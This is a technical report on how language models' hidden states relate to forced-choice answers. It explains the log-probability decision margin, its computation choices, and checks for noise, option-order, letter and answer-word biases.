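# How changes in a language model's hidden states relate to the answer it chooses

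## Hidden states, answer options and the decision margin

A language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every word or word-piece that could come next. When the text is a question with a fixed list of answers, the model's choice is the answer with the highest probability, and the gap between the answers' probabilities measures how strong that choice is. To produce these probabilities, the model computes a long series of intermediate vectors, called hidden states. Anyone with the model's files can record these vectors, compare them between two versions of a question, or overwrite them while the model runs. This report covers how changes in hidden states relate to the answer, and how to tell whether a given change affected it.

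### From text to hidden states

Text enters the model as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the common design, in which the model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The hidden state is the vector for one token position after one layer. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states has 4,096 numbers.

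A layer adds to the hidden state and does not replace it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update from layer $\ell-1$ to layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

The attention term brings in information from other token positions, while the feed-forward term works on one position at a time. Because the state is a running sum, many papers call it the residual stream.

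Attention in these models reaches only backward, so a token's state can't depend on later tokens. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* points out that the last prompt token is therefore the only position with access to the whole input. The model also computes the next token from this position, and that token is the answer if the prompt ends where the answer should begin. This is why so many of the experiments take their measurements at the last prompt token.

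### From the final state to probabilities

Three operations turn the last layer's hidden state $h$ into probabilities. The model first normalises $h$: in the widespread variant RMSNorm it divides the vector by its own root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Call the result $z$. The model then takes the dot product of $z$ with a stored output vector $u_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary, which gives one score per token, the logit. Finally the softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one:

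$$P(t) = \frac{\exp(z \cdot u_t)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_s \exp(z \cdot u_s).$$

The logarithm of $P(t)$ is the token's log-probability. It is zero for a certainty and more negative the less likely the token.

A model's output probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves every probability unchanged. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of the unfinished sentence "She poured the milk into the", where "cup" and "glass" may both be likely. Raising both logits equally does not affect the choice between them, but a much smaller change in their difference can reverse it.

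### Forced choice, decision margin and flip

In a forced-choice task, the model must select one of a fixed set of answers. In *When Correct Decisions Hide Internal Stress*, Zhao, Han and Hovy (2026) show a model an image with two captions labelled A and B, ask which fits better, and record the hidden state immediately before the answer token. Many other experiments use exam questions with options A to D.

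The decision margin is the log-probability of one option minus that of its competitor. It is positive when the first option is more probable, negative when the competitor is, and zero when they are tied. With natural logarithms, the margin is measured in nats, and a margin of $m$ nats corresponds to odds of $e^m$ to 1 for the first option over the competitor.

When there are more than two answer options, papers differ in which pair they compare to calculate the margin. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the strongest competitor's score from the score of the option the model selected. This margin is never negative, so its sign cannot show whether the answer changed. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the strongest wrong option's score from the correct option's score, so a negative margin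 means an error. The safest way to track a preference across two versions of a prompt is to compare the same two options in both.

A flip is a change in which option the model selects, though some papers use the word more narrowly. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) counts only changes between a correct and an incorrect answer. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would raise its multiple-choice counts by 20 to 40%. Flip rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

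### Why the normalising term cancels

For options of one token each, the margin has a simple form (an option that spans several tokens needs a sum of such terms). Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives $\log P(t) = z \cdot u_t - \log Z$. The term $\log Z$ depends on the whole vocabulary, but it is the same for every token, so subtracting option B from option A removes it:

$$m = \log P(A) - \log P(B) = (z \cdot u_A - \log Z) - (z \cdot u_B - \log Z) = z \cdot (u_A - u_B).$$

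The log-probability margin between two answers equals the difference between their logits, which is the dot product of the normalised final state and a fixed vector, $u_A - u_B$. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) calls this vector the readout direction and points out that someone who can see only the two log-probabilities from a commercial service can still compute the dot product exactly. *MetaSteer* (2026) gives the same identity and stresses that it follows from the algebra of the softmax, whatever the model has learned.

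A sampling temperature $T$ divides every logit by $T$. The $\log Z$ term still cancels, but the margin is also divided by $T$, so margins are comparable only at equal temperature. The margin is linear in the normalised state $z$, not in the raw state $h$. Under RMSNorm, doubling the length of $h$ without changing its direction leaves $z$, and hence every logit, unchanged. An edit to $h$ can also affect the logits by changing the number by which RMSNorm divides the whole vector.

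### A worked example

Suppose a model gives option A a log-probability of −0.5 and option B a log-probability of −1.4. Rewording the question without changing its meaning then shifts these values to −0.8 for A and −1.0 for B.

| | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of A | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Log-probability of B | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| Decision margin (nats) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Odds of A against B | 2.46 to 1 | 1.22 to 1 |
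| A's share of the two options' probability | 71% | 55% |

The model answers A both times, but the rewording removes most of its preference for A, and lowering the margin by just over 0.2 nats more would change the answer. The last row is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, which *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) reports for a model choosing between the digits "2" and "3". This quantity ignores the probability on all other tokens, which here is about 15% before the rewording and 18% after.

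These numbers could come from logits of 4.1 and 3.2 for the original wording (with $\log Z = 4.6$) and 5.0 and 4.8 for the new wording (with $\log Z = 5.8$). Option A's logit then rises by 0.9 while its lead falls by 0.7, so anyone tracking only A's logit would wrongly conclude that the rewording had strengthened the answer.

The margin compares only two answers, so an increase in it does not establish which answer the model will choose. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of which number a model picks when several are acceptable, describes an edit that raised the log-odds of 17 over 23 by 0.403 nats but lowered the probability of 17.

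### Three sources of hidden-state change

Hidden states can differ because the input differs. Hu and colleagues took 500 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and rewrote each in six ways, some changing the grammar and others adding a distraction. The model Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the original questions correctly, but it got 193 of the 2,394 rewrites of those questions wrong, about 8%. Wani and colleagues altered pictures from a visual question set by shifting them, rotating them or writing text on them. The small model Qwen3-VL-2B changed its answer for 6.2% of the shifted pictures and 19.2% of those with a misleading caption.

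An edit during the run changes a hidden state while keeping the prompt and the model fixed. The experimenter can replace the state with the matching one from another run (patching) or add a chosen vector to it (steering). These edits often have small effects, which the margin can measure even when the answers stay the same. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends the logit difference because it captures partial effects that leave the ranking of tokens unchanged, and because it is unaffected by anything that raises both options' logits equally. One edit in *When Every Choice Is Correct* raised a margin in all eighteen cases, by 0.074 nats on average. That multiplies the odds by about 1.08, which will rarely change the answer.

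The remaining source is a change to the weights, the stored numbers that define the model. Fine-tuning changes them deliberately, while quantization changes them as a side effect of storing them with fewer bits to save memory. Dutta and colleagues compared quantized models with their 16-bit originals and found that accuracy stayed within 2 points on seven tasks, although up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Accuracy held steady largely because wrong answers tend to have small margins, so rounding changes them more often, and some of them change to the right option. In one 4-bit version of Llama2-70b, 13.2% of incorrect answers changed, compared with 5.0% of correct ones.

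Coarser arithmetic can also change a model's answers without changing its stored weights. In *HiFA4*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran only the attention calculation of Qwen3-8B in 4 bits. The direct version lost 1.12 percentage points of accuracy across their tests, but 16.3% of its MMLU answers differed from the 16-bit model's.

### Four outcomes

Whatever the source, the hidden state may move a lot or hardly at all, and the answer may flip or stay.

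| | Same answer | Answer flips |
|---|---|---|
| **State barely moves** | Nothing of note has happened | A near-tie has tipped over |
| **State moves clearly** | The margin may have grown, shrunk or stayed | The movement may have caused the flip, or only accompanied it |

The same model can produce slightly different numbers for the same prompt when it is run with a different batch of requests, because the batch can change the order of additions and therefore the rounding. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), such a difference flips a token only where it exceeds the gap between the top two candidates, as can happen in a near-tie.

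Movement without a change of answer is common, and this case causes the most confusion. A test that records only answers counts it as "no effect", which can be badly wrong. In the worked example, such a test gives the same result for margins of 0.9 and 0.2. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) measured how much probabilities changed while answers stayed the same in 13 models that take images as well as text. The probability of the original answer moved by 4.56% to 11.55% on average, depending on what the experimenters altered.

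A test that records only hidden states has the opposite problem. Two different prompts always produce somewhat different states, and much of the difference may have no bearing on the options. Hu and colleagues observe that two rewrites can both move the state far while only one changes the answer. Zhao and colleagues design their test around this problem. They keep only the trials where the model picks the right caption in both orders, then compare how far the state moves for a caption that contradicts the image and for a harmless rewording. The contradictory caption moves it further in all three model families they tested. They call this a sensitivity rather than a failure, which seems right, since a caption with a different meaning ought to produce a different state.

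### Which models the evidence comes from

Nearly all of this research is in preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Nearly all of it uses open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, because recording or editing a hidden state requires those files. Most of the models have between 70 million parameters (Pythia, in Xu's experiments) and about 30 billion (Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B), and a few have 70 billion. Some, mainly from the Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 families, take images as well as text.

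Closed commercial models don't expose their hidden states, and only some provide the log-probabilities needed to compute the margin. Chlenski and colleagues could compute log-odds for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which give users no log-probabilities. They compared eleven models on yes-or-no reading questions, using both the log-odds and how much the log-odds changed when a sentence was deleted from the prompt. For the median pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.718 for the log-odds and 0.451 for the effects of deletion. Two models that give the same answers may therefore respond quite differently to the same change in the prompt, so a result about Qwen or Llama is weak evidence about a closed model until someone tests it on that model.

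## How to compute the decision margin

The decision margin is the difference between two answers' scores. It depends on which competing answer is used, which tokens count as each answer, how longer answers are scored, and where in the output the scores are read. These choices can reverse a result. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, compressed the small model SmolLM2-1.7B to 4 bits and tested whether it preferred correct answers to invented ones. After compression, its accuracy rose by 9.8 points when they averaged the log-probabilities of each option's tokens and by 0.8 points when they summed them, but fell by 13.6 points when they listed the options with letters and compared the letters' scores.

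### Which competitor

Take a question with options A, B and C, of which B is correct. An edit to a hidden state changes their log-probabilities from −0.5, −1.4 and −2.5 to −1.5, −2.0 and −0.6, so the model's answer flips from A to C. Four definitions of the margin give:

| Margin | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pair: A minus B | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Chosen option minus its strongest rival | +0.9 | +0.9 |
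| Correct option (B) minus the strongest wrong one | −0.9 | −1.4 |
| Original choice (A) minus its strongest rival | +0.9 | −0.9 |

Only the last one changes sign.

A fixed pair of one-token options suits experiments that edit hidden states, because the pair has a single readout direction that stays the same in every condition. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* compares "2" with "3" throughout in such experiments. The drawback is that a third option can win without affecting the margin's sign.

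The margin between the chosen option and its strongest rival measures confidence and can be computed without an answer key. Wani and colleagues use it, and so does *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026). But it can never be negative, because the chosen option always has the highest score. If the choice flips, the margin is computed from the new choice's score, and in the example it is 0.9 both before and after the flip.

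*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses a negative margin for the correct option to describe models that output a wrong answer even though their hidden states contain evidence for the right one. This margin doesn't detect flips between two wrong answers, and it is undefined for questions without a correct answer.

A margin that catches every flip compares the option the model chose on the original prompt with the strongest rival in each condition. It is the original choice's score minus the rival's. On the original prompt, this is the clean margin, which is positive unless there is a tie. The margin becomes negative exactly when another option overtakes the original choice. The strongest rival may differ between conditions (here B before and C after), so the change in the margin can mix two comparisons. It makes sense to also report the margin between a fixed pair of options, which measures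 how far the preference between them moved.

Even a well-chosen margin may give a different result from a count of flips, since a few near-ties can flip while most margins move the other way. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026), the average margin against the best competitor agreed with the raw probabilities but not with the flip counts. Some of these results depended on a single model. In one comparison, the effect on flips depended on Mistral-7B and the effect on probabilities on Llama-3.1-8B.

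### Which tokens count as an answer

A model's vocabulary usually contains several spellings of the same answer, such as "Yes" and "yes", each with and without a leading space. Code that looks up the wrong spelling still returns a number. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in an image. They compared the logits of lower-case "yes" and "no" without a leading space, but the model always wrote the capitalised forms with a leading space.

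On the hardest 3,000 questions, this comparison turned 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers into "yes". Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.761, compared with 0.822 using all eight spellings. Token numbers differ between models, so the lookup has to use each model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The same eight numbers gave an F1 of zero on two models with other vocabularies.

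The usual way to pool spellings is to add their probabilities and then take the logarithm. Suppose "A" has probability 0.30 and " A" (with a space) has 0.10, while "B" has 0.35 and " B" has 0.01. Then

$$m_{\text{unpooled}} = \ln\frac{0.30}{0.35} = -0.154, \qquad m_{\text{pooled}} = \ln\frac{0.30+0.10}{0.35+0.01} = +0.105.$$

Pooling changes the leading answer from B to A. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* pools the spellings of each digit in this way, and *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) does the same for five spellings each of "True" and "False".

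Jayakumar and Thilak instead take the highest-scoring spelling of each answer, because greedy decoding, which always outputs the most probable token, would write "B" in this example. Sampling at temperature 1 would produce A slightly more often than B. The maximum is the right choice for predicting greedy output, but the sum seems the better default for hidden-state experiments, because an edit that only moves probability from "A" to " A" should not count as a change of preference.

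Pooling does make the margin slightly harder to relate to the normalised final state $z$. With one token per option, the readout direction is fixed. With several spellings, it becomes

$$\nabla_z m = \sum_{a \in A} w_a u_a - \sum_{b \in B} w_b u_b,$$

where $w_a$ is one spelling's share of its answer's total probability (0.75 for "A" and 0.25 for " A" above). These shares vary with the prompt, so the direction does too. If one spelling has nearly all of the probability, the difference is negligible.

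### Answers of several tokens

The log-probability of a longer answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it. For example, an option whose two tokens have log-probabilities of −0.7 and −0.1 has a total of −0.8, which is lower than the −0.6 of a single-token competitor.

| | First option | Second option | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
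| Average per token | −0.4 | −0.6 | +0.2 |

The sum favours the second option, and the average favours the first.

Summing the token log-probabilities gives the log-probability of the string, so the margin is still a log-odds. This method assumes that the exact string is what matters. Since no token can raise the total, long options are at a disadvantage even if the extra words add nothing to the meaning.

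Averaging assumes that the number of tokens is irrelevant to the preference. The result depends on how the tokenizer splits the words, and it is no longer a log-odds, so $e^m$ doesn't give odds. Averaging can also over-correct, because the second half of a word is often nearly certain given the first, which raises the average. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) tested whether models prefer a singular or a plural verb. After the early stages of training, the average score of a two-token singular verb was always above that of its one-token plural.

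Other corrections divide by length in characters or bytes, which removes the dependence on the tokenizer. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) also describes a correction based on mutual information, which subtracts the option's log-probability without the question:

$$s(a) = \log P(a \mid \text{question}) - \log P(a).$$

This correction removes the advantage that phrases get from being common in any context. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed evaluation standard, prescribes it for three datasets but prescribes no correction for BoolQ, where the answers are the single tokens "yes" and "no". *In Case You Missed It* (2024) calls the choice of correction partly arbitrary and notes that this choice affects how models rank.

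When the same model answers two versions of a prompt, subtracting $\log P(a)$ doesn't affect the change in margin, because the term is the same for both versions. Dividing by length still affects it, because a 0.4-nat change in a two-token option counts as 0.2, while the same change in a one-token option counts as 0.4.

Listing the options in the prompt and comparing their letters avoids the problem, since each letter is normally one token. It also keeps the algebra simple. With longer options, the later tokens follow different text, so their normalising terms no longer cancel, and the margin depends on hidden states at several positions. However, letter scores measure something different. Among other things, they include a preference for certain positions in the list. Abbas and colleagues compared 64 changes in accuracy caused by compression. The changes under letter scoring had a correlation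 of only 0.10 with those under averaged option text, although measurement noise alone would have limited the correlation to about 0.77. Letter scoring also requires a model that follows instructions. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) scores the text of the options because its models were trained further on raw text and can't be assumed to follow instructions.

### Where to read the scores

Options that begin with the same token must be compared at the token where they part. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, the model writes numbers digit by digit, so 17 and 15 both start with "1". The shared digit cancels:

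$$\log\frac{P(17)}{P(15)} = \log\frac{P(1)\,P(7 \mid 1)}{P(1)\,P(5 \mid 1)} = \log\frac{P(7 \mid 1)}{P(5 \mid 1)}.$$

The comparison is therefore between "7" and "5" after the "1", using the final hidden state at the position of that "1". At the end of the prompt, the margin would be exactly zero because both answers start with "1".

A number's score also has to account for where the number ends, because "1" is both an answer and the start of "17". *When Every Choice Is Correct* scores each number as its digits followed by a non-digit. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, specified a similar rule for totals from 0 to 24, but the code applied it only to numbers that begin a longer candidate. Re-scoring a sample under the full rule changed the expected totals by at most 0.008 points, so the error had little effect in that sample.

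Formatting can unexpectedly give answer options the same first token. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (*Scoring the Wrong Question*, 2026) examined a prompt that asks for a rating of a summary and ends without a space. Adding a space before each rating raised the options' total probability on Qwen3-4B from about 0.00001 to 0.994. But all five ratings then began with the same space token, so the first token no longer distinguished them. Converting each option to tokens as a continuation of the complete prompt, including the chat template (the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins), shows whether the options share a first token.

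Where possible, the prompt should end so that the next token has to be the answer. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) ends its prompts with "Answer: (", so a letter naturally comes next. How the space before the letter is tokenized also matters. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that every model it tested was more accurate when the space and the letter formed one token, and this change alone put a different model at the top of the ranking.

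### Probability outside the options

The margin depends only on the ratio between the two options' probabilities. It is 0.69 nats when they are 0.60 and 0.30, and also when they are 0.000002 and 0.000001, even though the model will then almost certainly write something other than either option.

Guo and colleagues used a prompt that quotes an exam question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asks whether 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 out of 100 readers would get it right. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave the letter A a probability of about 1.0 and the five numbers a combined probability of about five trillionths. Many evaluations rescale the probabilities of the listed options to sum to one, which hides how little probability the model gave them.

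Across three Qwen3 models, the rescaled forecasts had an average AUROC of 0.493. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. When Guo and colleagues started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", nearly all of the probability moved to the numbers and the AUROC rose to 0.615.

They recommend measuring the total probability of the options' first tokens and treating a median below 0.5 as a warning. That threshold is sensible, but a total above it doesn't guarantee that the model would choose one of the options. If A has probability 0.27, B has 0.25 and one outside token has 0.48, the options total 0.52, but greedy decoding would still produce the outside token. Recording the most probable token for each prompt shows directly whether it is one of the options. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical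 Language Models* (2026) did this and found that it was A or B on all 384 prompts.

A low total makes the margin a poor guide to what the model would write, but the margin may still contain information. Guo and colleagues also tested a confidence score based on asking the model whether its own answer is true. The median total probability of "True" and "False" was below one ten-millionth in all three Qwen3 models. The probability of "True" alone ranked correct answers no better than chance. Rescaling "True" against "False", which ranks answers in the same order as the margin, gave an AUROC of 0.660 on exam questions and 0.860 on trivia. Only testing a score against what it is supposed to measure can show whether it is informative.

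A high total can also be misleading. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) notes that a valid letter may just begin a sentence rather than give an answer, as "A" does in "A good question".

With commercial services, an answer option may be missing from the returned list of most probable tokens. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) requests the top 20 tokens and estimates a missing option's share from the leftover probability. A margin computed from this estimate is partly a guess. A missing token can't be more probable than the 20th on the list, so it is safer to use the 20th token's probability to compute a lower limit for the margin in favour of the option that is present.

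### Agreement with generated answers

Early chat models often wrote a different answer from the one with the highest first-token probability. *My Answer is C* (2024) found a mismatch on 51.4% of MMLU questions for Llama2-7b-Chat. The model's accuracy was 41.0% when scored by its written answers and 34.9% when scored by first token. In *Look at the Text* (2024), the gap was about 21 points for Gemma-7b but 0.4 for Mistral-7b.

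Recent studies found closer agreement between the highest-scoring option and the written answer, at least for some models, but agreement still has to be measured for each model and task. Guo and colleagues had three Qwen3 models answer reading questions with a letter, and the highest-scoring option matched the greedy answer whenever they could extract one. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) compared written ratings with the most probable rating. Qwen3-8B wrote its most probable rating for 95–99% of items, depending on the question, whereas OLMo did so for as few as 58%. Both models put nearly all of their probability on valid ratings, so tokens outside the options can't explain OLMo's lower figure.

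Extracting the answer from the generated text can also introduce errors. Jayakumar and Thilak used a program to extract "yes" or "no" from the text. On three additional models, the F1 from the extracted answers matched the F1 from the token scores to four decimal places. On a fourth, InstructBLIP, the program searched the wrong part of the text and counted every answer as "yes".

The calculations above don't cover a model that reasons before answering, because the margin at the start of its reply describes the answer it would give without reasoning. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) lets the model write a short rationale, then adds the original answer cue and scores "YES" and "NO" after the cue. The resulting margin is specific to that rationale, and sampling another rationale may give a different margin.

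### What to report

Numerical settings belong in the report as well. In Abbas and colleagues' tests of six models at 8-bit precision, regrouping the same questions into different batches changed 0.8 to 6.4% of the choices, compared with at most 0.6% at 16 bits. For another team to recompute the margin, a report must state:

- the exact model version, numerical precision, batch size and padding (the filler tokens that make prompts equally long);
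- the complete prompt after the chat template, down to the final space, with any text placed at the start of the reply;
- which option is subtracted from which, and whether both stay fixed across conditions;
- the token numbers counted for each option, and whether the code adds their probabilities or takes the largest;
- for longer options, whether scores are summed, averaged or otherwise corrected, and what marks the end of an answer;
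- the position where the scores are read, and the reasoning text before it, if any;
- the temperature, if the log-probabilities include one;
- each option's log-probability before any rescaling, the total on all options, and how often the most probable token was outside them;
- how often the favoured option matched the generated answer, with the decoding settings and the rule for extracting that answer.

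## How to check that the margin measures a preference

A correctly computed margin can still reflect something other than the content of the options. Suppose a model gives option X a margin of +1.8 nats over option Y when X is listed first, and −0.6 when X is listed second. The model then favours whichever option is listed first. The checks below each change something that should not affect the preference and measure how far the margin moves. Repeat runs come first, because a shift means little unless it exceeds the variation between two runs of the same prompt.

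### Repeat runs and the noise floor

The noise floor can be measured by scoring the same prompts several times while varying only the computing conditions, namely which other prompts share the batch and whether the software reuses stored results from an earlier request (a cache). The floor is the largest difference between scores of the same prompt, and a single measured shift below it could be noise.

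Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, revised in 2026, measured this noise floor with 48 prompts on four open-weight models. The floor was below a millionth of a nat for Muse Glimmer and two Gemma 4 models, because a software setting made each prompt's score independent of the rest of its batch. That setting isn't available for Qwen 3.8 27B, whose margins moved by up to 0.25 nats when the batch changed. They also moved by up to 0.31 nats when the software restricted the output to the two option letters, although this restriction wouldn't change the margin in exact arithmetic. A 0.2-nat shift in one of this model's margins after an edit would therefore be weak evidence that the edit had an effect.

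These differences come from rounding. In BF16, a common 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Computing in 32 bits makes the rounding errors smaller, but different hardware can still give slightly different results, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Another remedy is to run one prompt at a time with no shared cache, as in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026).

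Margins that repeat exactly from run to run can still be too coarse to show small changes accurately. Nearly all of Muse Glimmer's scores on Mohammadi's flight questions were multiples of 1/16 of a nat, so a true change of 0.02 nats could appear as zero or as about 0.06.

Users of a hosted model can't control these conditions, so they have to estimate the noise from the model's outputs. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) sent each of 493 requests twice to Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each listed option instead of text. The same option had the highest probability both times in 98.6% of cases, and the probabilities changed by 0.012 on average.

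Noise also inflates the average size of a shift, because random movement in either direction counts as movement. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, correct for this by running each condition twice and computing

$$y = (\Delta m)^2 - \frac{n_1^2 + n_2^2}{2},$$

where $\Delta m$ is the observed shift in margin between two conditions, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the differences between the repeats within each condition. A difference between two runs has twice the noise variance of one run, which is why the formula halves the sum. If $(\Delta m)^2$ averages 0.25 over many items and the noise term averages 0.09, the systematic shift is $\sqrt{0.16} = 0.4$ nats rather than 0.5.

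### Option order

The next check is to swap the two options and compute X's margin again. Let $c$ be the preference for X's content and $b$ the pull of the first position. The margins from the example then give

$$c + b = 1.8, \qquad c - b = -0.6,$$

$$c = \frac{1.8 + (-0.6)}{2} = 0.6, \qquad b = \frac{1.8 - (-0.6)}{2} = 1.2.$$

Half the sum of the two margins estimates the preference for content, and half their difference estimates the effect of position. When the effect of position is larger than the preference, as it is here, swapping the options changes which content the model chooses, so the check clearly fails.

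This split assumes that the two effects add. A single swap can't test this, because two measurements always fit two unknowns, but longer lists can. *AnyJev Technical Report* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rotated lists of 20 options so that every option occupied every position once, then averaged each option's log-probability. If the effects added exactly, the average would contain no position effect, and reversing the original list would change no answers. Reversal changed 33% of answers before averaging. After averaging, it still changed 14% on one task and 18% on the other, so the effects add only approximately. The approximation is still useful, because averaging raised accuracy on both tasks for all eleven models.

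The effect of position also varies between questions. *JEV versus LLMs* found that Jev leaned towards the second option in one study and had almost no average lean in another, although its developer reports a lean towards the first option. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that position mattered most when the two options were close in value. Swapping the options for every item is therefore safer than estimating one correction and applying it everywhere.

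If only $c$ is reported, a model that always picks the same position (margins of +3 and −3) looks the same as an indifferent one (margins of 0 and 0), because $c = 0$ for both. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) calls the first case a position lock and warns that averaged choices can't distinguish it from indifference.

A strong pull from the order of the options can create a false finding. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed tests of whether models favour their own writing. For Llama 3.1 70B, the order decided 72% of the comparisons with its own product descriptions, against 26% of those with other models' descriptions. Its own descriptions won 83% of the comparisons that came out the same way in both orders, but 63% of all trials. In the raw figures, the model seemed to favour its own texts less than those of other models, with a difference of −0.195. Among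 comparisons that content decided, the difference was +0.019.

The averaging should use margins, not probabilities. Margins of +1.8 and −0.6 correspond to probabilities of 0.858 and 0.354, whose mean, 0.606, converts back to a margin of only 0.43. *OSCAR* (2026) derives the size of this loss: for small preferences, averaging probabilities multiplies the estimate by

$$1 - \tanh^2(b/2).$$

With $b = 1.2$ the factor is 0.71, and with $b = 4$ it is 0.07, so a real preference almost disappears.

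Accuracy can stay almost the same despite these flips, as it does under quantization. In *MM-SystemOneBias*, reordering the options changed 24.19% of Qwen3.8-27B's answers but lowered its accuracy by only 0.21 points. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) asked twelve models questions about social stereotypes and found that swapping the options changed between 0.0% and 72.6% of choices, depending on the model.

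Experiments that edit hidden states also need to present the options in both orders. If an edit raises X's margin by 0.5 nats when X is first and lowers it by 0.5 nats when X is second, it has strengthened the bias toward the first option and left the preference for X unchanged. Someone who tested only one order would wrongly conclude that the edit changed the preference by 0.5 nats.

### Letters and answer words

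An ordinary swap changes an option's letter along with its position. In an example from *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), Phi-3-mini was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off. It answered "A" in all four orderings, whether A stood for heat, electrical, solar or light. The model may favour the letter A or the first position, and these four prompts can't show which.

Reversing the letters while keeping the order separates the two. Let $b$ now stand for position alone and $\ell$ for the pull of the letter A:

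| Position of X | Letter of X | Margin for X | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | $c + b + \ell$ | +1.8 |
| Second | B | $c - b - \ell$ | −0.6 |
| First | B | $c + b - \ell$ | +1.0 |
| Second | A | $c - b + \ell$ | +0.2 |

The first three rows give $c = 0.6$, $b = 0.8$ and $\ell = 0.4$. If the effects add, the fourth margin should be +0.2, so a measured value far from that would show that they don't. If they do add, averaging all four margins removes both pulls.

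MM-SystemOneBias shows why the letters need reversing as well as replacing. The model JEV-27B-VL changed 2.18% of its answers when numbers replaced the letters, but 14.28% when the letters were in reverse order. In other cases, the bias doesn't come from the letters. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) replaced them with arbitrary two-character codes in a task where a Qwen model picks the best image, and the model still chose the first image in 51.8% of calls, against 27.8% expected by chance. A model may also settle on the content of its answer before the letter, so an edit can affect one and not the other.

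A model can favour an answer word such as "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. Asking the question in both directions checks for this, because the same judgement then requires "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. Mozo Quesada and colleagues asked whether sentence 1 was more stereotypical than sentence 2, then swapped the sentences. In one result, the probability of identifying the stereotypical sentence was 1.00 in one order and 0.005 in the other, so the model gave the same word both times. They also cite a test that replaced the labels 0 and 1 with "no" and "yes" but kept the attached descriptions. This changed about 70% of one open-weight model's answers.

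Where a question has no natural reverse, it is possible to estimate a word's pull from many unlabelled inputs. Zhang and colleagues average each label's probability over such inputs and divide most of that average out. In terms of the margin, the correction is

$$m_{\text{corrected}} = m - \alpha \ln\frac{\bar p_{\text{yes}}}{\bar p_{\text{no}}},$$

with $\alpha = 0.75$ in their experiments. If "yes" averages 0.7 and "no" 0.3, the correction is 0.64 nats. The method assumes that the true answers are not heavily one-sided, and it does harm where they are: if 90% of the correct answers are "yes", much of the apparent bias is knowledge. Subtracting the same constant from two margins has no effect on the difference between them, so this correction matters for claims about what the model prefers, and not for the size of an edit's effect on one prompt.

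### Size of the option set

Adding a third option should not affect the odds between the other two if each option's score depends only on that option and the question. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. A language model can violate it because the new option is also new text in the prompt, which changes the final hidden state and can therefore change the other two logits by different amounts. The odds can then shift even though the softmax's normalising term cancels out of them.

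Rajput and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and decision rules, then tested the condition on Jev with customer requests and news items. They measured the margin between the correct label and its strongest rival before and after adding one option. Every type of added option moved the margin, with a systematic shift of 0.20 to 0.52 nats on the two main datasets, compared with 0.15 to 0.17 nats of noise between runs. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, shifted the margin by 0.20 to 0.23 nats.

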